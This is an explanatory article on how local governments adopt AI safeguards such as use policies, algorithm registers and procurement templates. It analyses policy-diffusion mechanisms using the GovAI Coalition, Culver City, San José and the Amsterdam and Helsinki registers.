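# How AI safeguards spread, or fail to spread, among local governments

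## Local AI safeguards and the four ways a policy spreads

Cities, counties and other local governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, answer residents' questions, read license plates, route school buses and allocate social services. Many have also adopted rules for that use. A safeguard is a rule or practice that limits, discloses or checks a local government's use of AI. Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments offer four explanations: governments learn from each other's results, copy governments they look up to, compete with rivals, or do what a higher government makes them do. These explanations lead to different expectations about how fast AI safeguards will spread and whether they will change anything once adopted.

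### How AI gets into a local government

AI arrives by four main routes, and only some of them pass through a formal decision.

The simplest case is a worker using their own account. The reporter Steven Hsieh found in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) that Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, used ChatGPT to write laws, policies and official messages. Hsieh had an export of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell used a free account, according to the summary in AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). A single prompt produced an anti-discrimination policy that passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Spell says that every ordinance gets human review. Nobody told the council before its votes that ChatGPT had drafted the text, and Kingsland has no documented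 policy on AI use. Because a free account needs no purchase order, ordinary city business would not have brought Spell's use of ChatGPT before the council.

AI comes in more openly through an office software license. A city that already pays for a suite of office programs can give its staff an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, and its technology department at least knows about the tool and can set terms for its use. San Francisco's guidelines, for example, set different data restrictions for different licensed tools, according to *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a Coates' Canons guide from the University of North Carolina's School of Government.

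Cities also buy AI systems for particular jobs, such as gunshot detectors or chatbots for residents. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how such purchases work. In the full process, a department identifies a need, the city asks for proposals, staff score them, lawyers settle a contract, and the system goes into use. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten colleagues had rated every vendor from 1 to 15 on each criterion, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Some cities also require the council to approve every contract.

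Finally, a vendor can add AI to a product the city already has. Six of the 19 employees described struggling to switch off AI features added to software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that is even harder to spot, in which a contractor hired for some other task uses AI to do it.

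Johnson and colleagues found that most AI in the seven cities they studied did not go through the full purchasing process. Cities got it instead with purchasing cards, through free subscriptions, as donations, or on "piggyback" contracts, in which a city signs on to terms that another government has already negotiated. This happens because cities let staff buy things below a certain price at their own discretion, on the theory that cheap purchases are low-risk, and much AI is cheap or free. The data company Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. Practice varies, though, and one large city in the study sends even donations through a central review. The study cannot establish what share of AI skips the full process nationally, because its sample was small, skewed toward large cities, and recruited mostly through the researchers' own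 contacts. But price thresholds are common in public purchasing, and they were in place long before anyone considered AI.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Local governments have responded with rules of five kinds.

- A use policy is a government's internal rules on how its staff may use AI tools. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires staff to acquire every AI service, free ones included, through the town's standard procedure for technology.
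- An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki both have one, as Jameson (2024), in *Accountability and Transparency in Urban AI*, describes.
- A purchasing requirement sets conditions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of governments that San José started, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form that asks a vendor to describe its system, including the data behind it and the conditions under which the vendor tested it.
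- An audit or impact-assessment law obliges someone to test a system, or to work through its likely effects, before or during use. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year.
- A surveillance ordinance requires public approval before the police or other agencies acquire surveillance technology, and a ban rules a technology out. San Francisco bars its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, an example in Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, in *AI Localism in Practice*.

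The New York law covers both private and public employers, so it fits the definition of a safeguard somewhat loosely, but it is among the best-known local audit laws. Bans may also be getting broader. In late November 2026, Portland, Oregon, was considering a one-year pause on AI software, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026).

No safeguard covers every route by which AI enters a city government, so a city can adopt a good one and still leave most of its AI uncovered. A vendor questionnaire misses workers' free accounts, which involve no negotiation with a vendor, though a use policy can govern them. When a city buys below the price threshold, it generally accepts the vendor's terms as they stand, and piggyback contracts often leave no room for new terms. Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had therefore set up a separate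 AI review outside the purchasing process.

### Diffusion and its four mechanisms

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Neighboring cities can have similar policies without diffusion. If two councils each write an AI policy because both read about the same chatbot, neither has influenced the other. The review *Transnational diffusion* summarizes the consensus definition as "a consequence of interdependence" and sorts the explanations for diffusion into four classes. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses the same four classes and is the study of US cities that most directly tests them against each other.

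Learning means adopting a policy because its results elsewhere look good, or rejecting it because they look bad. Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, whatever its results. Shipan and Volden, who call emulation "imitation", illustrate the difference with two children. One sees what happens when somebody touches a hot burner and avoids the stove. The other sees an older brother jump off the garage roof and jumps too, paying attention to who jumped rather than to the consequences.

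Competition means that a government adopts or avoids a policy because of what its rivals for firms, residents or money do. The standard example is American welfare policy, where a state may hold benefits down for fear of attracting poor people from its neighbors. Competition can also encourage adoption, as when everyone gains from building to the same standard. Coercion means that a government adopts a policy because a higher government requires it or attaches money to it. US states, for example, raised their drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway funds. A higher government can also block local policies through preemption, which means passing a law that forbids or overrides local rules on a subject.

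These four mechanisms can lead to different results. If cities learn from one another, the safeguards that spread should be the ones that do some good. If they emulate, a small town may adopt a big city's policy without the staff to carry it out. Competition can keep cities from adopting a rule even if each would prefer that they all had it. Shipan and Volden doubt that coercion by higher levels of government will often produce the best policies.

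In practice the motives are hard to separate, even up close. One of Spell's ChatGPT sessions in Kingsland concerned an ordinance on data centers. The ordinance is an example of diffusion, though it is not an AI safeguard because it does not govern the city's own use of AI. Transformer reported that Spell had heard talk of a possible data center, wanted building standards in place, and found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, elsewhere in Georgia. This looks like learning if Spell checked how such rules had worked, and like emulation if the appeal was DeKalb's name. It may have been neither, since existing text saves drafting time. An outsider with only the two documents could not tell what the motive was, because the documents would look equally similar in every case.

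### The adoption curve and four ways to fail

Plot the share of governments that have a policy against time and the line often looks like a stretched S. A few leaders act early, most governments follow within a fairly short period, and a few laggards trail in at the end. A simple model produces this shape. Let *p* be the share that has adopted. Suppose that the hazard, the chance that a government adopts in a given period if it has not done so before, rises in proportion to *p*, because each adopter adds to the influence on the rest. Then the rate of new adoptions is the hazard times the share still to act:

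$$\frac{dp}{dt} = b\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *b* measures how strongly adopters influence the others. With 10% of governments on board the rate is 0.09*b*. It peaks at 0.25*b* when half have adopted, and it is back to 0.09*b* at 90%, when there is plenty of influence and hardly anyone left to receive it. The S alone does not prove diffusion, however. Governments that never looked at each other could trace the same curve if they differed in wealth or need and each acted when its own problem became bad enough.

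A safeguard can fail to spread in several ways, and they do not all show up on such a graph.

An AI safeguard may never reach some local governments, in which case the share that have adopted it levels off well below 100%. In September 2026, Coates' Canons reported that many local governments across the United States still had no policy or guidelines on employees' use of AI.

A policy may arrive late. Seattle introduced an AI policy in 2023, among the first US cities to do so according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. Centralia, a small city in Missouri, adopted one for its staff in September 2026, according to *'An extra layer of protection'* (Berlin, 2026). The three-year gap matters because AI use was also spreading during that time. The useful measure is therefore the adoption lag, which is the time between AI use reaching a given share of governments and a safeguard reaching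 the same share.

Adoption on paper, or passing a safeguard without carrying it out, is harder to detect. In some of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, the employees who ran AI reviews had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A researcher counting policies would still count those cities as adopters.

A government may also repeal a policy it passed, and a count of first adoptions misses this too. The Trump administration did something close to a repeal when it revoked the Biden administration's requirements for federal agencies' use of AI.

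### What happened with smoking rules

The closest thing to a full test of the four mechanisms among cities is a study of tobacco rules. Shipan and Volden tracked all 675 US cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000, using data from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They then estimated how likely a city without a given rule was to adopt it each year, controlling for factors such as local income and education and the state's smoking rate.

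A list of adoption dates contains no motives, so the two researchers built a stand-in for each mechanism:

- For learning, they took the share of the state's population that already lived under a local rule of the same kind. The more people a policy covers, the more there is to learn from.
- For competition, they added up the population of all cities within ten miles that lacked the rule and divided it by the city's own population. A town beside a rule-free city five times its size scores 5.0, and the city scores 0.2. Ten miles is about as far as diners will drive to a restaurant.
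- For emulation, they asked whether the nearest bigger city in the state already had the rule.
- For coercion, they asked whether the state had passed its own law, and whether that law preempted local ones.

All four mechanisms mattered. The table shows the change in the odds that a city adopts a rule in a given year. The first column of results comes from models that test one mechanism at a time, and the second from a model that includes all of them. The third uses each measure's value from two years earlier, to see which effects last. The percentages in the second and third columns were calculated from the published coefficients.

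| Measure | Tested alone | All together | All together, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: 10 more percentage points of the state's population under a local rule | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Competition: one standard deviation more exposure to rule-free neighbors | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Emulation: nearest bigger city has the rule | about three times as high | +58% | +28% |
| Coercion: state has its own law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
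| Coercion: state law preempts local rules | −94% | −94% | −94% |

These changes are relative to a low adoption rate. In an average year, about 1.5% of the cities that could still adopt a given rule did so, and a 58% increase raises that to roughly 2.4%.

The estimated effect of emulation shrank most when the other mechanisms were added to the model, which suggests that much of what looked like copying a big neighbor was learning from cities in general. Emulation also faded fastest: after two years its coefficient had dropped by nearly half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while those for learning and competition had each dropped by less than a quarter. This fits the theory that a city wanting to resemble a leader does so promptly or moves on to something else, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful and a neighbor without a rule remains a threat until it adopts one.

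City size affected the strength of three of the four mechanisms. Each additional percent of the state's population under local rules raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000, presumably because bigger governments have more staff to study what others have done. Having a bigger neighbor with the rule raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger, and this effect disappeared at around 1.2 million people. Competition mattered mainly for small cities, and between two adjoining cities of equal size its effect disappeared once each had about 147,000 residents. State coercion held back large and small cities alike, although the researchers had expected large ones to resist it better.

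Two limits of the study matter for AI safeguards. First, the sample includes no city with fewer than 50,000 residents, which leaves out Kingsland and most other American municipalities. If the trend by size continues downward, small places should rely even more on emulation, but that is an extrapolation. Second, "coercion" here covers only state laws that made local action less likely. The model has no measure for a mandate or grant that makes a city adopt something, which is what people usually have in mind when they propose that higher governments step in. A footnote in Shipan and Volden shows that pressure from above can have odd side effects. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules before preemption took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before.

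### Why AI is not like smoking

The smoking study is a good guide to what each mechanism looks like in data, but it is less useful for predicting how strong each will be for AI, for three reasons.

A council that restricts smoking in restaurants knows where the restaurants are, but councils often don't know where AI is being used, partly because employees can use free tools. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Coates' Canons, 70% of employees who regularly used AI at work reported using free public tools. Even purchases can be hard to track. A technology director told Johnson and colleagues that the city had little ability to see what departments bought below the price threshold. Neighboring governments see even less, so they cannot easily learn from another government's AI use or feel threatened by it.

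AI products also change quickly. Cigarettes changed little between 1975 and 2000, so a restaurant smoking rule written early in that period still worked at the end. New York City's current guidance explains that it replaces preliminary 2024 guidance on generative AI and now covers "agentic" features, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as producing text. Seattle has revised its 2023 policy to bar emotion analysis and social scoring. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to recheck the document every quarter. In the smoking data, a city drops out of the analysis once it has passed a rule, because its work is finished. But a city that adopted an AI policy in 2023 and never reviewed it may have a policy that misses most of what its staff now use. Rapid change probably hinders learning more than emulation, since a city can copy a policy's text in an afternoon but may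 need years to judge its effects.

The third and probably most serious difference is that the harms are hard to see. Anyone in a restaurant can smell smoke, but Eslami and colleagues stress that AI systems can be opaque even to experts and that people tend to over-rely on their output even when it is wrong. The officials who might notice a problem often lack the means to do so. One team in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues bought a chatbot without considering that it might give false answers. A privacy specialist in another city asked vendors for their accuracy figures but could not tell whether the figures were good. When the vendor of a gunshot detector supplied no evaluations, one department had to develop its own measures to find out whether the detector worked.

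If harms are hard to see, so are the benefits of preventing them, which makes the smoking study's measure of learning less reliable for AI safeguards. Shipan and Volden measured cities' opportunity to learn by counting how many people lived under antismoking rules, without observing whether cities studied the results. They defend this measure by arguing that the laws proved successful, since cities seldom repealed them and health research showed that they could reduce smoking without driving away restaurant customers. They add that where evidence of success is limited or missing, it is harder to say what cities learn from each other. Most AI safeguards lack such evidence, so a rise in adoptions across a state could come from cities learning that the rules work or from cities copying untested rules.

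## The case that cities learn from one another

A city writing its first AI rules must find out whether vendors will explain how their products work, who on the staff can review a purchase, and how long the review will take. Other cities have already had to answer these questions. Those who think cities learn from one another argue that cities with good answers pass them on, so safeguards improve as they spread.

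The GovLab, a research group that collects local AI rules in a public repository, argues in *AI Localism in Action* (2025) that local efforts often get lost on internal drives, so other cities start from scratch. If cities published their policies along with evaluations and accounts of what went wrong, others could adapt them and spot common mistakes early. The GovLab concedes that cities rarely monitor or share their initiatives, so its argument is partly a proposal.

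Several networks are trying to help cities learn from one another. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026) describes a National League of Cities forum where mayors, council members and technology staff meet every quarter to evaluate AI tools and write guidance. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, which Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York City founded in 2018, connects cities internationally. Bloomberg Philanthropies and Johns Hopkins University have started a Mayors AI Forum with ten founding mayors, partly to spread "proven use cases from city to city" (Bloomberg Philanthropies, 2026). Such networks can therefore speed up the use of AI as well as the spread of safeguards.

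The GovAI Coalition is the best place to look for evidence that cities learn from one another, because it publishes templates that anyone can compare with the policies cities later adopt.

### How the GovAI Coalition grew

The GovAI Coalition began after companies hesitated to answer San José's questions in 2023 about how their products handled privacy and data, according to its official history, *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other governments had the same complaint. San José called a meeting in the first week of November, and about 50 agencies came. By December 7 the group had more than 100, and a slide in the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* (2023) read "Together we have leverage". A vendor has more reason to answer a form that a hundred customers use than questions from one city.

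Membership then grew quickly. The figures below come from the Coalition's own *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), its one-year slides and a later set of slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The 2026 figures come from *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

| Date | Agencies | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 50 | not given |
| December 2023 | over 100 | not given |
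| March 2024 | over 150 | over 400 |
| Late 2024 | over 500 | 1,600 |
| August 2025 | over 850 | over 2,500 |
| April 2026 | over 900 | over 3,000 |

The number of agencies seems to be leveling off, although the rounding makes it hard to be sure. The US Census Bureau counts roughly 90,000 local governments, including school and water districts. Even if every member were an American local government, the Coalition would have reached only about 1% of them, and the public list in the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* also includes state departments and foreign councils. But many members are large, and by March 2024 members together already served about 100 million Americans.

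On April 7, 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn the Coalition into an independent nonprofit. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported that the change would take about nine months, with an interim sponsor handling the money until then. The city made the change because volunteers did most of the work and because, according to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight, some foundations did not want to fund a government-run project. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 for the transition. No city, including San José, will have a reserved seat on the new board.

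Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the nonprofit also plans to earn money from events, training and private sponsors. Private sponsorship could become awkward for a group that formed because vendors would not answer questions. The Coalition already keeps companies out of activities that may involve procurement, but it does this so that vendors aren't disqualified from later bids.

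### What members get and what they promise

In March 2024, four months after the first meeting, the Coalition published seven tools, most of which correspond to stages of a purchase. Suppose a parks department wants a chatbot. Purchasing staff ask the vendor to complete the AI FactSheet. A reviewer named under the city's AI Policy follows the AI Policy Manual through a risk analysis, an impact assessment, public engagement and preparations for launch. The city's legal staff help adapt the Vendor Agreement's ten provisions, which cover matters such as bias, human oversight and auditing, and the procurement officer attaches the agreement to the contract. If the chatbot later leaks confidential information, cybersecurity staff follow the AI Incident Response Plan.

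The two remaining tools are the most clearly designed for learning. The Use Cases are agencies' accounts of AI projects they have tried, including the pitfalls. The Vendor Registry lets agencies read completed FactSheets and tell each other how a vendor performed. The Coalition has since added a hub of contracts that other governments can use, a guide to measuring AI projects, and a repository where members can upload the policies they adopt.

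Joining the GovAI Coalition commits an agency to very little. Under the joining agreement, the agency keeps "complete authority to adopt or not adopt" anything the group produces. It must credit the Coalition for any text it uses as a foundation, and in return it can vote on the leadership and sit on committees. When the City of Tucson (2024) announced that it had joined, its chief information officer, Chris Mazzarella, cited access to best practices and talented people "at no cost to our citizens". The Coalition cannot compel members to adopt its templates, so coercion by the network itself is an unlikely explanation when they do, but learning and emulation are both possible.

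### One template in San José and Culver City

The GovAI Coalition's template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, shows how policy text spreads from one agency to another. The March 2024 version has blanks for the agency's name and job titles, and margin comments by Leila Doty, a privacy and AI analyst in San José, explain which parts to customize.

San José adopted its own version, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), on June 28, 2024. Culver City, a Coalition member and city of about 40,000 people in Los Angeles County, followed on March 13, 2026, with the policy in *Culver City and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The table compares the three texts.

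| Provision | Template, March 2024 | San José, June 2024 | Culver City, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Eight | The same eight, reordered, with small edits | The same eight, one of them reworded |
| Who coordinates AI reviews | Chief AI officer or equivalent | Digital privacy officer | Chief information officer |
| Prohibited uses | Six examples | Five of the six, without the ban on autonomous weapons | All six, plus deepfakes and discriminatory uses |
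| Reporting harm | To a supervisor and the privacy officer | Also to employee relations, within 24 hours | To a supervisor and the city manager's office, immediately |
| Retiring a system that no longer helps | Stop, or phase out if stopping would disrupt services | The chief information officer must approve any phase-out, which must deal with data ownership and portability | The city attorney must first agree that the system no longer helps |
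| Discipline | Up to dismissal | Up to dismissal | Up to dismissal, but not for an AI system's errors when staff used it properly and in good faith |

Culver City kept most of the template nearly word for word, including the statement of purpose, the definition of AI and the duty to review systems before using them. Doty had advised agencies to replace the six sample bans with a list of their own and to define each one. Culver City kept all six and pasted in her sample definitions with the label "Example definition" still attached. It also kept the template's acknowledgment of "over 150 state and local agencies", which was the Coalition's size two years earlier.

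Culver City's main cut was the chief AI officer, whose duties it gave to existing officials. Doty's comments had suggested something similar for agencies without such an officer. The city also added several provisions about employees. An AI review must consider the likely effect on staff, and the policy exempts AI use in labor-representation activities unless it involves city data or systems. These additions seem more likely to have come from local discussions with staff than from another city, although Culver City gives no reasons for them.

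The city's own drafting also made the policy's scope unclear. One new clause limits the policy to official work that staff do with city systems or resources, while another covers all work for the city "whether or not" staff use city equipment. An employee who drafts a memo at home on a free ChatGPT account, without using any city data, could reasonably conclude either that the policy applies or that it doesn't.

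The template gave Culver City a reasonably complete policy to start from, but it did not include the improvements San José made when it applied the template to itself. Culver City's policy has neither the 24-hour deadline nor the list of issues for a phase-out.

### How many governments use the templates

In March 2024, the GovAI Coalition set a goal of having 100 agencies with policies or practices that drew on its templates within a year. A survey at its April 24 meeting counted about 90 agencies that "have adopted or are adopting" its materials, according to the Coalition's slides. But this figure combines finished policies with work in progress and does not distinguish between templates. Most agencies at that point were still researching or drafting an AI policy. By June, the Coalition described its goal as 100 agencies adopting "some part" of the templates, a looser standard that a city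 could meet by using a single form.

The August 2025 slides mention that members have created policies from the templates but don't give a number. They report that the registry held more than 50 FactSheets, against a target of 200 by March 2025, and that members had shared more than 50 use cases, against a target of 45 by the same date. So agencies were more willing to describe their own projects than vendors were to fill in the form, which roughly fits San José's early experience with vendors.

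### Results, cost and feasibility

To learn from one another, cities need to know the results of each other's policies, and none of these figures measures results. A city can join a network, download a template and pass it without anyone checking whether residents are better off.

The timing strengthens this objection. When the Coalition polled its members in December 2023, 9.1% had a policy, 45.5% were drafting one and 45.5% planned to. (Those percentages match one, five and five out of 11, so the poll may have had only 11 respondents.) Three months later the template was out. The cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed up to June 2024 were still in the first year of their new AI reviews. The Coalition therefore had very little local experience to draw on, and it took a good deal from the federal government instead. It deliberately aligned its templates with President Biden's executive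 order on AI, draft White House guidance for federal agencies, and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The definition of an "AI system" came from the executive order and is still in Culver City's policy, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A defender of the networks can reply that cities learn in stages. Before a city can find out whether a safeguard protects anyone, it has to know whether ordinary staff can run it, whether vendors will accept it and what it costs. Another city can answer those questions within months. The Coalition's materials contain a lot of this information. The quick-start steps in GovAI Coalition (2024) call for people in cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology leadership, plus a volunteer "AI expert". Existing staff can fill these roles, and one person can take several. According to the later slides,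 the volunteer need not know much about AI at the start. The steps also advise a city to ask its police and other departments how they currently use AI before it decides which uses to ban, because it might otherwise ban something it already does.

The Coalition also seems to correct its own work. By June 2024, three months after the launch, its policy committee was already changing the Vendor Agreement to deal with products that rely on another company's AI. A city would probably notice this gap when it tried to use the agreement on a real contract.

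This reply is persuasive about the early years, but it supports a narrower claim than the networks usually make. It gives a reason to think the networks spread rules that cities can carry out. Those rules may not reduce harm, since some may be easy to carry out only because they demand very little. The argument from stages also gets weaker with time. San José has had its policy for more than two years, long enough to count how many systems its reviewers rejected or changed and how many incidents staff reported.

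The best evidence of learning would be a city that dropped or rewrote a safeguard because of what happened in another city. Documented cases are hard to find. Seattle is a Coalition member, and its new bans on emotion analysis and social scoring match two of the template's sample bans. But the European Union's AI Act also restricts both, so the match does not show that Seattle got the idea from the template.

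The Coalition's revision of its own template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), is a better candidate for evidence of learning. The new version separates the jobs of privacy officer and AI officer. It also adds an optional exceptions procedure that lets a department director approve an AI tool in an emergency. The AI officer then reviews the decision within 30 days, unless the agency sets another period. Under another optional section, agencies that block certain AI sites redirect staff to a page of approved alternatives, so that they are less likely to move city data to their own devices. These changes seem to reflect experience with staff getting around a ban, though the Coalition does not explain why it made them.

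Culver City's policy has none of these changes, even though the Coalition was offering updated templates by August 2025, seven months before the policy took effect. The City of Dripping Springs's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), from a small Texas city near Austin, includes one of the changes, a simplified form of the exceptions procedure. The policy, which went to the city council in December 2025, credits the Coalition's model but departs much further from the template than Culver City's does. It leaves out the equity principle, the AI FactSheet and the rules for retiring systems, and adds duties under Texas law, its own approval form, a list of five permitted chatbots and a ban on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

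Dripping Springs is not on the Coalition's public member list, although that list covers only part of the membership. If it is not a member, the revised template reached a non-member but not Culver City, which had joined. Culver City may have started drafting before the new version came out. In that case, the Coalition had no reliable way to get a correction to a member already working from the old text.

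## The case that cities copy the form and not the practice

Culver City left the label "Example definition" in its finished AI policy, which suggests that somebody pasted in the text without reading it closely. This fits the argument of some sociologists that organizations often adopt a rule because respectable organizations have it, and that staff may then carry on much as before. If they are right, AI policies spread mostly through emulation, and a count of cities with policies is little evidence of how those cities handle AI.

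### Why organizations copy each other

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell made the best-known version of the argument in 1983. They wanted to explain why organizations in the same field look so alike, and doubted that efficiency was the reason. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews the theory and the decades of research that followed.

DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organizations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from a state or another powerful body. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organization that doesn't know what works tends to imitate peers that seem successful or influential. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, whose members learn in training what a proper organization does and carry those ideas from job to job. Mimetic and normative pressure both produce emulation.

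A city writing its first AI policy faces the kind of uncertainty DiMaggio and Powell described, because hardly anyone has measured whether such policies prevent harm. But its staff know that Boston, San José and Seattle have policies. A city manager who proposes a similar one can tell the council that the city is following accepted practice, and can say so again if something goes wrong.

Copying would do little damage if cities carried out what they copied, but Meyer and Rowan (1977) suggest why they might not. They argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the structures society expects of them. When those structures interfere with the work, organizations keep them separate from it, which sociologists call decoupling. A city that decouples a safeguard adopts it only on paper. Decoupling depends on outsiders taking the organization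 at its word, which gives the organization a reason to avoid close inspection.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson collect examples from other fields. Managers at Sweden's railway expected a radical reform to cause near chaos, but trains and supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. Among American companies that introduced long-term pay plans for chief executives, late adopters were less likely than early ones to carry them out. Another study found that companies' share prices rose when they adopted a respected practice, whether or not they implemented it. The evidence on motives for adopting practices is more mixed. An influential early study concluded that early adopters want better performance and later ones want respectability, but a 2009 study found both motives in both groups.

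The theory predicts that cities' AI policies will resemble each other more than the cities do, that some cities will adopt rules they have no use for, and that cities will do little to carry out their policies, especially if they adopted them late.

The prediction about need is hard to test because staff almost anywhere can open a free chatbot, so nearly every city has some use for a policy. Individual clauses provide better evidence. Culver City kept the GovAI template's sample ban on autonomous weapons, which San José had dropped, and it is hard to think of a local problem that the ban addresses. San Francisco, by contrast, clearly needed rules for an AI tool it was giving to its whole workforce. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city updated its AI rules around the time it gave 30,000 employees access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in the summer of 2025.

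### The dispute over the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers

Debate about form and practice in local AI safeguards began early. On September 28, 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the world's first two city AI registers. In Amsterdam Smart City's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch AI registers to detail city systems*, Touria Meliani, then a deputy mayor of Amsterdam, said the aim was "to create as much understanding about algorithms as possible".

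The registers were meant to describe where and how each city used an AI system, what data it was trained on, how the city had checked it for bias and other risks, and how people worked with it. They also named a responsible person and department and let the public send comments.

The registers listed few systems at first. Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI* reported that Helsinki listed five, four of them chatbots and one used by the public library. Amsterdam listed three. One controlled parking, one routed residents' complaints about public spaces to the right department, and one estimated the likelihood that someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists. Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, promised that the register would eventually include all the city's algorithms.

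Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the project in an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He conceded that eight systems were "not many" but saw several reasons for enthusiasm. The registers presented AI as an ordinary utility for jobs such as parking, to be governed by the practices cities already use for other services. A city could easily add entries, and other cities could start their own registers. Cities could then tell each other which kinds of AI worked and for whom, and so avoid repeating mistakes. Floridi's boldest claim was that it did not matter whether anyone checked the registers, because the mere possibility of being watched would improve what cities did.

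Floridi also cautioned that openness might not be enough to build trust, and said that public feedback needed "real teeth". He thought residents should have a say while a city is planning a system, when they can still change it.

Cath and Jansen (2021), who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied in *Dutch Comfort* that Floridi was romanticizing the registers. They objected mainly to what the registers left out. The two registers still had only eight entries between them, and none covered policing or welfare, where algorithms have done some of their worst damage. A Dutch court had recently ruled against a government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government disclosed so little about how it worked. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit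 fraud. Registration was voluntary, and Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that an official who wanted to keep such a system secret would have registered it.

Cath and Jansen found gaps even in the register's coverage of systems that Amsterdam did list. The parking entry left out the scanning vehicles that private companies drove around the city. Another entry described an experiment that monitored whether people kept 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic, but the register did not mention police trials of facial recognition in the same places. Sometime in 2021 the city removed the distance monitor from the register's homepage, although its page stayed online, and they could not find out why.

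They called uncritical praise of such measures "ethics theater", by analogy with airport-style security that makes people feel safer without protecting them. They argued that a list of harmless systems makes AI in general look harmless and lets a city skip the question of whether to use AI at all.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Cath and Jansen call the registers a "laudable first step", hope that they succeed, and think it is too early to judge their effects. Floridi accepts that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. They disagree mainly about the claim that departments will behave differently because they are being watched. The weakness of this claim is that a department will change its behavior for fear of the register only if it expects its system to be listed. If listing is voluntary, a department can leave out an embarrassing system, so the register puts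 the least pressure on departments with something to hide.

Cath and Jansen are less convincing when they criticize Amsterdam's register for omitting police tools. They acknowledge that it covers only the municipality's own systems. The police are a separate authority, so the city probably could not have listed their tools by itself. Cath and Jansen's deeper objection, that cities seldom need AI, would apply equally to a complete register.

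Amsterdam and Helsinki won international praise within weeks for describing eight fairly uncontroversial systems in their registers. They are not examples of emulation, because they had no earlier city register to copy, but they show how little a city has to do to earn a good reputation for its AI safeguards. Another city that wanted the same praise would need little more than a website describing a few chatbots.

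### What the policy texts have in common

Use policies provide more material than registers because far more cities have them. By the autumn of 2023, Boston, San José, Seattle and Tempe had all published guidance for their staff. *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI* (Jordan, Pine and Geraghty, 2023) compared these policies to help other local governments. The Christian Science Monitor's *With little federal guidance, US cities take lead on AI policymaking* reports that the question Kate Garman Burns got most was what other people were doing. Burns ran MetroLab Network, a nonprofit that was then preparing policy guidance with 45 local governments.

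In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on digital rights, analyzed public policy documents from 21 American cities and counties. Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* lists the five features that CDT found they share:

- They draw on AI guidance from federal, state and other local governments.
- They call for AI use to comply with existing legal obligations.
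- They identify risks such as bias, unreliable output, and privacy and security problems, and make it a priority to reduce them.
- They make it a priority to be open with the public about AI use.
- They promote accountability and human oversight where AI plays a part in decisions.

In Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control*, Maddy Dwyer, a co-author of CDT's analysis, explained that the researchers had concluded that localities largely developed these policies by borrowing language and content. Dwyer considers this sensible because AI policy is hard to write and "localities don't have to go at it alone".

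The policies are less alike in their details. Fourteen of the 21 emphasize that staff are ultimately responsible for using AI properly, and at least a dozen address when staff must disclose using it. Santa Cruz County, California, requires a notice on anything staff make with AI's help. Baltimore forbids staff to use generative AI for decisions or public communications unless they check and refine its output. In Lebanon, New Hampshire, an employee who breaks the policy can lose access to AI tools or be dismissed.

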